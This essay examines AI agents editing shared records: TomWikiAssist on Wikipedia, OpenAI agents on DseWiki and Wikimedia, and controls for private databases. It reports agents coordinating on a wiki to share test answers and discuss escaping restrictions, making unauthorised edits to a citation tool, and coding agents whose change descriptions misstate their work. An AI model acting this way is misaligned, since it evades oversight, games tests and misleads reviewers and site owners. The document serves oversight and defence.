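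The agent also posted a complaint on the page about an editor. It objected to the word "clanker", an insult for robots, and to the use of the stop string. It also described questions about its operator's identity as an attack on a private person. It couldn't file the complaint on the administrators' noticeboard, so it asked uninvolved editors to consider doing so. It then lost access to its discussion page as well, and posted about the episode on a blog and on MoltBook, a social network for AI agents. On the blog it called the block fair but described the editors who had questioned it as hostile.

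These blog posts, which many news reports led with, are weak evidence that the agent decided by itself to protest. Its operator, Bryan Jacobs, said he might have suggested that it write about the episode, according to Particle.news. IBTimes UK's *Wikipedia Bans AI Agent for Spamming Articles* (2026) identifies Jacobs as chief technology officer of Covexent, which Malwarebytes describes as a financial modelling company.

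Jacobs seems to have thought that people overreacted. In an interview excerpted in Nieman Lab's *The Weekly Wrap* (2026), he said he was surprised how upset some of them got, and that they seemed disoriented and terrified. He has a point about the articles, since volunteers found them within days and The Wikipedian concluded that the agent had caused far more drama than damage. But editors were also worried about other agents. They had been discussing how to protect Wikipedia from AI agents since mid-February, in a thread that grew to more than 140 comments. Bluerasberry and colleagues point out that anyone can now set up an account like this agent's easily and cheaply.

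Editors soon suspected that they had found another AI agent. On 19 March they reported an account called HermeneuticMind, which was using a language model to edit a range of articles and ignoring warnings. This account never explained itself. It stopped editing, and an administrator blocked it.

### The guideline of March 2026

English Wikipedia had already adopted a guideline called *Writing articles with large language models* on 24 November 2025, according to Willison (2025). The earlier version of this guideline told editors not to use language models to generate new articles from scratch. TomWikiAssist's articles broke that rule too. The rule covered only new articles, so an agent could have rewritten half of an existing article without breaking it.

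The guideline of 20 March 2026 prohibits using language models to generate or rewrite article content, with two exceptions. Editors may ask a model to suggest improvements to their own writing and use some of the suggestions after checking them, provided the model adds no content of its own. They may also use models to translate articles from other language editions, under separate rules.

Lebleu, who had blocked TomWikiAssist, proposed the guideline with help from WikiProject AI Cleanup, volunteers who find and remove AI-generated text. Lebleu told 404 Media that the community had been too divided for an earlier guideline to last, but that cautious optimism was turning into "genuine worry" (Bluerasberry, Bri and colleagues, 2026, *AI ban, newspapers disrupt archiving; and antisemitism complaints*). By then, editors were struggling with a growing number of administrative reports about language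 models (404 Media, *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content*).

Adair (2026), in *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*, reports overwhelming support for the rule in a discussion among more than 40 editors. Gadget Review's *AI Agent Gets Banned From Wikipedia* gives the vote as 40 to 2, which is consistent with Adair's account. Some people thought the rule wasn't strict enough, including David Lovett, a veteran editor, who told Adair that he liked its spirit.

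The guideline covers the source of the text, while the bot policy covers how edits are made. A person who pastes a chatbot's paragraph into an article breaks the guideline even without running a bot. An agent that only repairs dead links might comply with the guideline, but its operator would still need bot approval. An agent now has almost no legitimate way to write articles, because bot approval wouldn't exempt its text from the guideline.

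Other language editions set their own rules. Ukrainian Wikipedia also prohibits using language models to write or rewrite whole articles, according to UA.News' *Ukrainian Wikipedia has banned the creation and editing of articles using AI*. Editors there may use AI to proofread, to search for sources, and to translate if they know both languages well, but they are ultimately responsible for what they publish. Like the English guideline, these rules mainly regulate text and do little to help volunteers tell whether an account is an agent.

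AI-written text is often undeclared. Lebleu worked with Pangram, which makes AI-detection software, to estimate how much new material on English Wikipedia came from AI. The software flagged about 20% of new articles and drafts in late 2025 and 15 or 16% in early 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *English Wikipedia Prohibits Editors From Using AI*. Lebleu calls these figures a very conservative lower bound. When tested on Wikipedia text from before ChatGPT, the software flagged none of it as AI-written.

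The decrease isn't good evidence that the March guideline worked, since much of early 2026 had passed before editors adopted it. The narrower guideline of November may have helped. Lebleu offers another explanation, that models are improving faster than the software that detects them, in which case the real share may not have fallen. Most of the flagged submissions came from new editors, many of whom may not have known the rules. Welcome messages and editing help now include information about the guideline.

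Enforcement is difficult because some people write like a language model. The guideline therefore calls for evidence beyond style before anyone imposes sanctions, and advises editors to check whether the text complies with Wikipedia's content policies. This protects innocent people, but it requires someone to open the sources. According to Lebleu, invented references have become much rarer, but citations to real sources that don't support the sentence are extremely common. Checking a real book may take a reviewer an afternoon, compared with a minute to spot an invented one.

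### DseWiki

DseWiki is a German-language wiki for programmers that accepts edits much as Wikipedia does. ICT Business' *OpenAI Agents Utilize Dormant German Wiki as Coordination Hub* describes it as dormant. In May 2026, AI agents began using it as a message board, where they shared answers to test questions and discussed ways around the restrictions on them. Seetharaman and Satter made the case public in a Reuters report of 4 September, *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*.

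The agents made their first successful edit on 24 May, according to tbreak. The wiki's moderator noticed what looked like spam on 2 June, and by 16 June the agents were making thousands of edits a week. Business Today (2026) reports that the moderator spent at least a few minutes every evening for six weeks deleting pages one by one, which added up to tens of hours. The agents responded by making backup pages.

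Seetharaman and Satter report that the agents made more than 15,000 edits, while Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) gives 18,000 messages. These figures don't really conflict, since "more than 15,000" is a minimum and both come from the same group of researchers. They may also count slightly different things, because one edit can add several messages to a page. About 18,000 is probably the better figure for messages.

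The agents signed their messages with 3,700 different names, or about five messages per name, so blocking names one at a time would have achieved little. DseWiki's moderator had no single account to block and no operator to write to, whereas a faulty Wikipedia bot usually has both.

Sydney Von Arx, who heads the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale, and Cormac Slade Byrd, an AI researcher, found the spam messages in late August, about three months after the first edit, while searching the internet for unauthorised activity by AI agents. They recognised the messages as the work of AI agents because of the superhuman speed of the posting and its focus on the kind of technical questions that AI companies use to train and test models.

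The researchers had several reasons to connect the agents with OpenAI. About half of the agents' names suggested a link to the company, and much of the activity in the server logs came from Microsoft's cloud service, which OpenAI sometimes uses. Neither is strong evidence alone, since anyone can choose a name and Microsoft has many other customers. The researchers also found that OpenAI employees had visited the site repeatedly. According to Fortune (2026), the agents' activity stopped abruptly after visits from addresses tied to OpenAI. The researchers inferred that employees had discovered the agents and shut them down, which would mean that the moderator's deletions hadn't stopped them.

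Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI officials had known about the incident for weeks without disclosing it. OpenAI later said it had seen the wiki activity as another example of misalignment (behaviour its developers didn't intend), which it had already described in its research. It said it had handled the July break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as a security incident and disclosed that publicly the next day. SiliconANGLE, which reported this explanation, added that OpenAI was still notifying others whom its models had affected less significantly.

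OpenAI's distinction may make sense inside the company, where one team studies models and another deals with break-ins, but it is less useful to the person who has to clean up the wiki. On Wikipedia, a bot's operator has to repair any damage the bot does, whether or not it has breached anyone's security.

DseWiki was one of many affected sites. Fortune reported that researchers had traced the agents to twelve more websites by 9 September. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that volunteers kept finding others.

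### The Wikimedia Foundation's search

After these disclosures, the Wikimedia Foundation checked its own sites for AI agents, mainly OpenAI's. It published the results in a statement on 5 October. Help Net Security's *Rogue OpenAI agents made unauthorized Wikipedia edits and millions of requests* (2026) names Selena Deckelmann, the foundation's chief product and technology officer, as the statement's author.

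The Wikimedia Foundation found edits to its wikis that it believes came from OpenAI's agents. Almost all were tests in sandboxes, which are pages for trying out the editing software, and none were on pages that general readers see. A few changed the settings of a citation tool. The Foundation calls these edits "potentially malicious" and thinks they were attempts to misuse the tool. According to Bot Mutiny's *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (2026), the Foundation also published a list of the edits, so outsiders can check them in the page histories.

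The Foundation points out that nobody sought approval for these agents. The lack of approval matters most for the edits to the citation tool. A few of the sandbox edits might have been acceptable on English Wikipedia as small tests without approval, if OpenAI had registered an account for the agent and named somebody responsible for it. Not naming anyone may be a bigger problem for those edits than not seeking approval.

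The agents' reading caused more trouble than their editing. They made millions of automated requests for data, crawled millions of pages, mainly on Wikidata and Wikimedia Commons, and sent hundreds of thousands of queries to a service for searching Wikidata. The Foundation believes this traffic may have contributed to a partial outage of that service in May. Khaleej Times' *Wikipedia operator says OpenAI rogue agents made 'potentially malicious' edits* (2026) reports that the traffic seemed to have triggered the disruption, a stronger claim than the Foundation's. Page histories record edits, not visits, so volunteers can't find this activity there.

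Some agents also tried and failed to misuse a public note-taking tool that the Foundation hosts. Others used it to take notes about their tasks. The Foundation found no evidence that agents had coordinated through its systems, as they had on DseWiki, or that anyone had compromised its systems or data.

The statement attributes the activity to OpenAI with some caution, mostly in phrases such as "we believe", and includes a complaint about how much effort the attribution took. In a reply quoted by Khaleej Times, OpenAI neither confirmed nor disputed the attribution. Spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the company appreciated the "detailed findings", was working with the Foundation to analyse the activity and would continue to share relevant information.

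Deckelmann wants AI companies, at a minimum, to make their systems easy for nonprofit website owners to identify and to let those owners choose how the systems interact with their sites. Bot operators on English Wikipedia already do something similar when they request approval. A volunteer with one bot can do this in an evening, so it seems reasonable to expect it of a company the size of OpenAI.

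### Undeclared automation

The agents edited in very different ways, but in each case the wiki had to find out about them for itself.

| | TomWikiAssist | DseWiki | Wikimedia's wikis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activity | Several new articles and other edits | About 18,000 messages | Almost entirely sandbox tests |
| Did the agents identify themselves? | Yes, after an editor made contact | Many called themselves agents, and about half used names that suggested OpenAI | The Foundation had to work out the source |
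| Who found them? | Volunteers checking new articles, within days | The moderator, as spam, after nine days; researchers, as AI agents, after three months | The Foundation, in an investigation published in October |
| Who responded for the agents? | The operator, in interviews | OpenAI, after press reports | OpenAI, after the Foundation's statement |

Approval and the bot flag cover only operators who apply for them. An operator who never applies can still run an agent, but the agent lacks the flag's privileges and its edits stay in the default feed.

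Reviewers are more likely to see an undeclared agent's edits than those an approved bot has marked as automated, but they don't know that a program made them. When an approved bot gets a date wrong, a reviewer can check the rest of its run for the same error, but if the mistake seems to come from a human newcomer, the reviewer will probably correct it and move on.

Operators of ordinary bots have a practical reason to get approval, since a program that makes twenty edits a minute stands out and soon gets blocked, but an agent can work at a person's pace. In the discussion that The Wikipedian describes, some editors argued that the rule on bot-like editing already covers agents, whatever technology they use. Others replied that an agent can do harm without editing fast or often. Both sides are partly right, since the rule does cover an agent's bad edits, but editors can apply it only after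 someone notices them.

Another editor thought it made no practical difference whether an account was an agent or a person pretending to be one. The distinction does not affect the decision to block the account, but it matters more afterwards. An agent's operator can easily start another copy, and editors who know they are dealing with an agent can look for that copy.

Wikipedia also gives an agent's operator little reason to be honest. TomWikiAssist answered truthfully when an editor asked, which made it easy to block. Under the March guideline, the operator of an article-writing agent gains almost nothing by declaring it, because the community won't allow the work anyway. Silence doesn't guarantee success either, since HermeneuticMind didn't explain itself and was also blocked. But operators would have more reason to declare their agents if doing so led to something they wanted, such as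 permission for a limited task.

English Wikipedia caught its agent within days, while DseWiki's moderator was deleting pages for six weeks. Wikipedia's rules may not explain this, because the wikis differed in many other ways. English Wikipedia has volunteers who check every new article. It also gets about 142,000 edits a day, so DseWiki's 18,000 messages, spread over six weeks, would have added only about 0.3% to its traffic. A bot policy wouldn't have helped DseWiki much, since nobody would have applied for approval. A few more moderators or a quick way to close the wiki to new edits would have helped more.

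The cases also include only agents that somebody caught. TomWikiAssist created new articles, which volunteers check individually, and Pangram's estimate covers only new articles and drafts. An agent that changed a few sentences in existing articles would face only the usual patrols and watchlists, and nobody has a good estimate of how many do this. The Foundation's investigation doesn't provide one, because it focused on a single company. TomWikiAssist, which one man had set up, ran on a different company's model.

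## Which parts would work for AI agents changing other shared records?

Wikipedia is an unusual shared record because anyone can edit it and thousands of people watch it. Many other shared records are private, such as a company's customer database or a catalogue that several shops maintain together. AI agents can already change some of these. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) surveys public documentation for 30 agent products. Thirteen are business platforms, and agents on eight of those update records, for example in customer databases.

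Rules are easier to enforce in a private database than on Wikipedia because the owner can refuse every change from a program without an account. That restriction would have kept the agents off DseWiki. But errors are harder to find because few people see each change, and an employee who spots a mistake may not know whom to tell.

### A named operator

Naming an operator works on Wikipedia because other people can write to that person, and can stop the bot if nobody answers. OpenStreetMap, a world map that volunteers edit, similarly asks operators in its *Automated Edits code of conduct* to publish a plan with their contact details, preferably including their real name. Compliance seems patchy, since OpenStreetMap's *Bot*, a public list of bots and their operators, carries a warning that it is far from complete.

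An AI agent may involve several organisations. Suppose a shop employee asks an agent to tidy the catalogue, and the agent runs on one company's platform with another company's model. If it deletes prices, the fault may lie in the instruction, the platform or the model. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) proposed identifiers that link an action to the agent and to its user, developer and deployer (the organisation that runs it).

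*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposed a separate ID for each instance of an AI system, roughly one chat session. It compares this ID to an aircraft's tail number, which leads to that plane's maintenance history. Two instances of the same system can behave differently because they have different instructions, or because one has malfunctioned or been hijacked. If an instance starts others, their IDs could point back to it. That would have helped on DseWiki, where the agents used 3,700 names.

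Chan and colleagues recommend only limited experiments with IDs for AI agents, and want services to stay open to agents without them. They think IDs are most worthwhile where agents can have a large impact, such as in financial transactions. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) warns that attackers could steal IDs or use them to target particular agents and their users.

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* found that, for 21 of the 30 products it covered, there was no documented practice of disclosing by default that the agent is an AI. Seven products published a stable name and network addresses that websites could use to recognise them, while six explicitly used names resembling that of an ordinary Chrome browser. The survey relied on documentation rather than tests, so some products may disclose more than it found.

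A name alone is also easy to fake. Petrillo and Müller say that "anyone can pretend to be 'AIbot'" in *Bot Traffic at Wikimedia*, a presentation to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet.

*HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026), a draft dated 1 September, describes a remedy that an IETF working group is discussing. The agent's provider creates a pair of matching keys, keeps one secret and publishes the other at a web address. The agent signs each request to a website with the secret key and includes that address. The website fetches the published key and uses it to check the signature. Someone who copies the agent's name but lacks the secret key can't produce a valid signature. ChatGPT Agent was the only product in the 2025 survey that signed its requests in a similar way.

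A valid signature proves only that someone with a key published at that address signed the request. Meunier and Major point out that it doesn't establish who operates the agent, whether it is harmless or whether it has permission for what it is trying to do. Signing is voluntary, and an operator can abandon one address and set up another. The method, which is still a draft and not a finished standard, would help websites recognise honest agents from one visit to the next, but somebody would still have to record who is responsible for them.

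A private database needs fewer controls than Wikipedia. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) distinguishes global identifiers, which work across the internet, from local ones, which work within one organisation's systems. The owner of a catalogue can give each agent its own account, link it to a named employee and number each run. The account should also list a second contact in case the employee becomes unreachable, because Yapperbot kept running after its operator disappeared.

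### Approval for each task

A short trial gives the Bot Approvals Group some evidence of how a bot will edit later, because the same program will make those edits. A trial is weaker evidence about an AI agent, which may treat two similar records differently even when its instructions haven't changed, or may choose its own tasks, as TomWikiAssist did.

OpenStreetMap requires operators to describe in detail the algorithm that decides which objects to change and how. They need the community's approval again to extend the task, and they can't get blanket approval for something as broad as fixing misspelled tags, because a misspelling can be a sign of another mistake. In one of OpenStreetMap's examples, a building labelled "houseq" looks like a house with a typing error. But the person who drew it was probably trying to square the building's corners, for which the keyboard shortcut is Q, so somebody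 should correct the shape as well as the label.

The operator of an AI agent can't describe an algorithm that determines each edit. They can name the model and publish its instructions, but these don't determine what the agent will do with an entry such as "houseq". Approval should therefore limit which records and fields the agent may change, which sources it may use and how many changes it may make. The database can enforce most of these limits through the account's permissions. For example, it can reject a price change from an agent that only has permission to correct addresses.

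For a one-off job, the agent can list proposed changes without saving any. People check the list, and an ordinary program then makes exactly those changes. This solves the problem of variation between runs, because the agent finishes its work before any record changes. It doesn't suit continuing work, such as handling suppliers' requests, where the owner needs random checks for as long as the agent runs and a new trial whenever the operator changes the model or the instructions.

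On some platforms, a person confirms each action instead. HubSpot's Breeze agents work this way by default, according to *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, but agents that start automatically can work in the background without confirmation. Confirming every change is like Wikipedia's semi-automated editing. It is practical for 20 changes, but a person who has to click through 2,000 may stop reading them.

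It can also be hard to tell who has agreed to a task. In *Automated edits code of conduct*, Ramm (2016) quotes Matthijs Melissen, who called OpenStreetMap's code "nearly impossible to comply with" because it demanded consensus. Ramm replied that an earlier version didn't require a formal vote and only asked operators to change or drop a plan that met significant objections. In *Follow up on last summer discussion*, Olbricht (2017) wrote that people didn't even agree on what counted as an automated edit.

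OpenStreetMap's volunteers enforce its rules, sometimes gently. Clifford Snow, a member of the group that handles disputes, once told an editor to publish a plan, give the community time to assess it (typically two weeks) and use a separate account. He sent the message as a zero-hour block, which ended once the editor had read it.

A company can decide faster because a manager can approve the task. But the manager may not know who relies on the records. HagermanBot's approval caused trouble on Wikipedia because nobody had asked the people it affected.

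### A mark on each change

Code-hosting sites provide the best evidence on how well marks work, because AI agents already make many changes there. Programmers keep code in repositories, which record the history of saved changes as commits, each with an author and a message.

GitHub, one of these sites, thoroughly marks the work of its own Copilot agent. GitHub's *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs* (2026) says that each commit lists Copilot as the author and the person who set the task as co-author, and links to a log of the agent's session. Since April the agent has also signed every commit, which lets people confirm that the commit came from the agent and that nobody has altered it, according to *Copilot cloud agent signs its commits* (2026).

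GitHub can do this because it runs the agent. Many other agents work through a programmer's own account and leave only a line of text. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026), a census of 180 million repositories, found 385,668 commits containing "Generated by Replit". It identified another tool, Aider, by a suffix on the names of 355 developers. Users can turn off all such traces in their settings, according to *Agentic Much?* (2026).

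Horikawa, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agent or Human?*, tested whether software could recognise agents' commits without the marks. They collected 7.8 million commits from 1,226 repositories, removed the marks and trained several detectors. Given one commit by an agent and one by a person, the best detector picked out the agent's about 86% of the time. But only about 6% of the test commits came from agents, and when the detectors had to label commits, at least two-thirds of those they labelled as agents' were people's.

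The detectors relied heavily on message length. A typical Claude Code message had 73 words, compared with 10 for a person's, and an operator could easily change its length. One detector that hadn't seen Claude Code in training did barely better than chance on its commits, although another ranked them correctly about 70% of the time. Some commits counted as human may also have been unmarked work by agents, so all these figures are uncertain.

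People aren't necessarily better at recognizing AI-generated changes. Horikawa and colleagues describe a maintainer who rejected a change to 95 files as probably AI-generated. The contributor said they had used AI tools only to complete lines as they typed, and the available evidence couldn't show who was right.

Marks that identify AI edits can also be false. TechRadar's *That is unacceptable in a professional development workflow* reports that Microsoft's code editor, VS Code, named Copilot as co-author of commits by programmers who hadn't used it, including some who had turned off its chat features. Microsoft reversed the change after complaints.

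People sometimes remove accurate marks on purpose. The Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* asks contributors to name the AI tool and model version in an "Assisted-by" line, while a person must sign off on the code and take full responsibility for it. In July, Brauner (2026) proposed in *coding-assistants* that "LLM" replace these details, because they gave software companies free advertising and added little useful information. According to a note sent with the proposal, at least one maintainer was deleting the lines. For a catalogue, the model's name is worth keeping, since someone who finds a fault in one version can then look for other changes that version made.

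Having the database mark an agent's changes is safer than relying on the agent or its operator to do so. The owner registers an account as an agent's, and the database permanently marks every change from it. Wikipedia's bot marks, by comparison, disappear after about a month. This approach leaves a large gap, because an agent that works through an employee's browser and account makes changes that look like the employee's own. The owner can forbid this, but the results on unmarked commits suggest that violations would be hard to detect.

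### Summaries and their authority

When a Wikipedia bot makes a faulty edit, its fixed summary can expose the bug because the summary doesn't match the edit. But an AI agent can write a new explanation for each change, including a persuasive one for a mistake.

Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, examined 23,247 pull requests by five coding agents. A pull request is a proposed change, submitted with a description, that a reviewer can accept or reject. They estimated that 1.7% had descriptions that clearly didn't match the code, with rates from 0.4% for one agent to 8.7% for another. Of the 432 complete or partial mismatches they sorted by type, 45.4% had descriptions that claimed changes the agent hadn't made, and 22% had descriptions that left out significant changes it had made.

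The 1.7% comes from a rough automatic score, which checks, for example, whether a description that mentions tests comes with changes to test files. People who checked a sample found that the score had missed 45% of the clear mismatches and that about a quarter of its flags were wrong. The true share may therefore be somewhat higher.

*How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) reports that agents' descriptions are generally coherent with their changes. Both results can be true, since most descriptions can be accurate while a few are seriously misleading. Neither study measures whether the stated reasons are true.

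Reviewers accepted 28% of the mismatched requests, compared with 80% of the rest. This doesn't show that they would catch a persuasive false summary. Some of the mismatched requests had placeholder text, which is easy to recognise, and reviewers may have rejected others because the work was unfinished.

The database can automatically record the old and new values, the account and the time. It should also check that the approval number covers the change, because an agent could cite a real approval for something else. The agent's reason should go in a separate field with a link to its source, so reviewers know which part of the record is a claim. A link to the session log, like GitHub's, would help them find the instruction behind a change. That information was missing when Cydebot and RussBot undid each other's work.

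### Should marked changes get less review?

Hiding bot edits from Wikipedia's default feed is reasonable if a bot's work is predictable and people will come across its mistakes in other ways. An AI agent editing a private catalogue may not meet either condition.

Without any filter, however, people may stop reading the feed. For *Don't Disturb Me* (2021), Wessel, Wiese and colleagues interviewed 21 people with experience of bots on open-source projects, and 12 mentioned noise as a problem, such as bots that were wordy or did too much. MusicBrainz's *Code of Conduct for Bots* limits bots on its music database to 1,000 edits a day so that users who want to can check them all. At ten seconds per edit, checking 1,000 edits would still take nearly three hours.

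Another option is to mark automated changes permanently and choose the review according to the risk. A supplier's record might have these rules:

| Change by an agent | Review |
|---|---|
| Removing a double space from a name | Random checks afterwards |
| Correcting a postal address | Random checks before the change takes effect, with a person checking unusual cases |
| Replacing a bank account number | A person confirms every change with the supplier first |

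The same program could make all three changes, but a mistake in the last would do far more harm than one in the first. A permanent mark would also let people find an agent's old changes if somebody discovered a fault a year later, without anyone having to read them all now.

Combining the mark with lighter review gives operators a reason to declare their bots, which is useful because detectors can't reliably find undeclared ones. Risk levels take work to set, and an operator in a hurry may rate every task as low-risk.

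These objections matter less in a private database. The database adds the mark whether or not the operator agrees, and the people who depend on a field can set its risk level, so separating the mark from the level of review is clearly better there. Open sites should probably separate them too, but offer declared agents some other benefit, such as higher data limits, so that operators still have a reason to declare them.

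### Undoing changes and their effects

Wikipedia's page history is useful because MediaWiki keeps every version and most of the harm from a wrong sentence is limited to the page. If a database overwrites an address without keeping the old one, it has no earlier version to restore. A company may also have to erase some personal data on request, so it can't always keep a complete history of its customer records.

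OpenStreetMap tells operators to keep whatever data they would need for a revert, but OpenStreetMap's *Automated edits* warns that reverting is difficult once people have edited the same features again. Operators must also work from current data, so that a bot doesn't overwrite a correction made after the bot downloaded its copy. An agent that spends an hour on a task can easily make this mistake. A database can prevent it by rejecting a change if someone has edited the record since the agent read it.

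Changes to many private records also set off actions elsewhere. If an agent enters the wrong bank account and the company pays an invoice that night, restoring the old number doesn't return the money. The review has to happen before the payment. The company could save the new number immediately but have the payment system use the old one until a person confirms the change. This delays good corrections too, so it makes sense mainly where a mistake is expensive.

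### Stopping an agent

The owner of a private database can stop an agent by disabling its account, much as a Wikipedia administrator blocks a bot, provided somebody on duty has permission to do it. A control inside the agent is less safe because the agent's operator can change it, as happened with the string that first silenced TomWikiAssist.

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* found documented ways to pause or stop 20 of the 30 products it covered, but none for four others that can act without supervision. On some business platforms, the only options are to stop all the agents or withdraw them from use. An employee will probably hesitate to stop a faulty agent that updates addresses if doing so also halts invoicing. Each task should therefore have its own account. Disabling that account should also cancel any of the agent's changes that haven't yet taken effect and stop any other agents it has started.

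MusicBrainz also has an automatic limit. Its users can vote on edits, and it blocks any bot with more than 2,500 edits still open for voting, even if nobody has noticed a mistake. A catalogue could also automatically suspend an agent if people reversed an unusual number of its changes.

### Correcting 2,000 supplier addresses

Suppose a group of hardware shops shares a catalogue in which 2,000 supplier addresses are out of date. Maria Lind, who maintains the catalogue, wants an AI agent to correct them using the official company register. She publishes the plan, and the shops' purchasing managers approve it as task 118.

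The approval lets the agent change only the postal addresses of the 2,000 listed suppliers. The agent works in 20 separate runs, each producing a batch of 100 changes. The shops continue to use the old addresses for two days while a reviewer checks the new ones. One change record looks like this:

| Item | Entry | Filled in by |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier | 4471, Harlow Fixings | Database |
| Old postal address | 14 Mill Lane, Leeds | Database |
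| New postal address | Unit 6, Canal Road, Leeds | Agent |
| Account and time | address-agent, 12 October, 10:42 | Database |
| Operator | Maria Lind | Database |
| Automated | Yes | Database |
| Approval and batch | Task 118, batch 7 | Database |
| Source | Link to the company register | Agent |
| Reason | "The register shows that the company moved in August." | Agent |

The reviewer filters the feed for automated changes under task 118 that haven't taken effect. She first looks at the 31 that change a supplier's country, and finds no mistakes. The database then picks 150 of the 2,000 changes at random. She compares each with the register and the supplier's website. Each comparison takes about two minutes, so all 150 take about five hours.

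She finds no errors in the sample. The 95% upper bound on the error rate, calculated as for a bot's trial, is about 2%, so up to about 40 of the 2,000 addresses could still be wrong. The purchasing managers accept this for postal addresses, though they wouldn't have for bank accounts, and the changes take effect.

Two days later, a supplier complains that a shop has sent returned goods to its accountant. Lind disables the agent's account and filters for the same batch, number 7. In that run, unlike in the others, the agent had copied the registered office even where it was an accountant's address. This affected 12 suppliers.

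Twelve errors are only 0.6% of the 2,000 changes, well below the bound, and a random check of 150 changes had a 39% chance of missing them all. For a 95% chance of catching at least one error in a batch like this, the reviewer would have had to check 21 changes from every batch, or 420 altogether, which would have taken 14 hours.

Lind rolls back the whole batch. For each supplier, the database checks whether the current address is still the one the agent saved. It restores the old address in 97 cases. Employees have since added floor numbers to the other three addresses, so the database leaves those for Lind to check by hand, and she finds that they are right. The rollback creates 97 change records that cite batch 7 and the complaint, and the earlier records stay in the history.

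The rollback also removes 85 good corrections. Lind clarifies the instruction about registered offices, asks for a new trial and has the agent propose those corrections again. Meanwhile, she searches the shipping records for anything else the shops sent to the 12 accountants. She finds three more parcels and has to ask for them herself.
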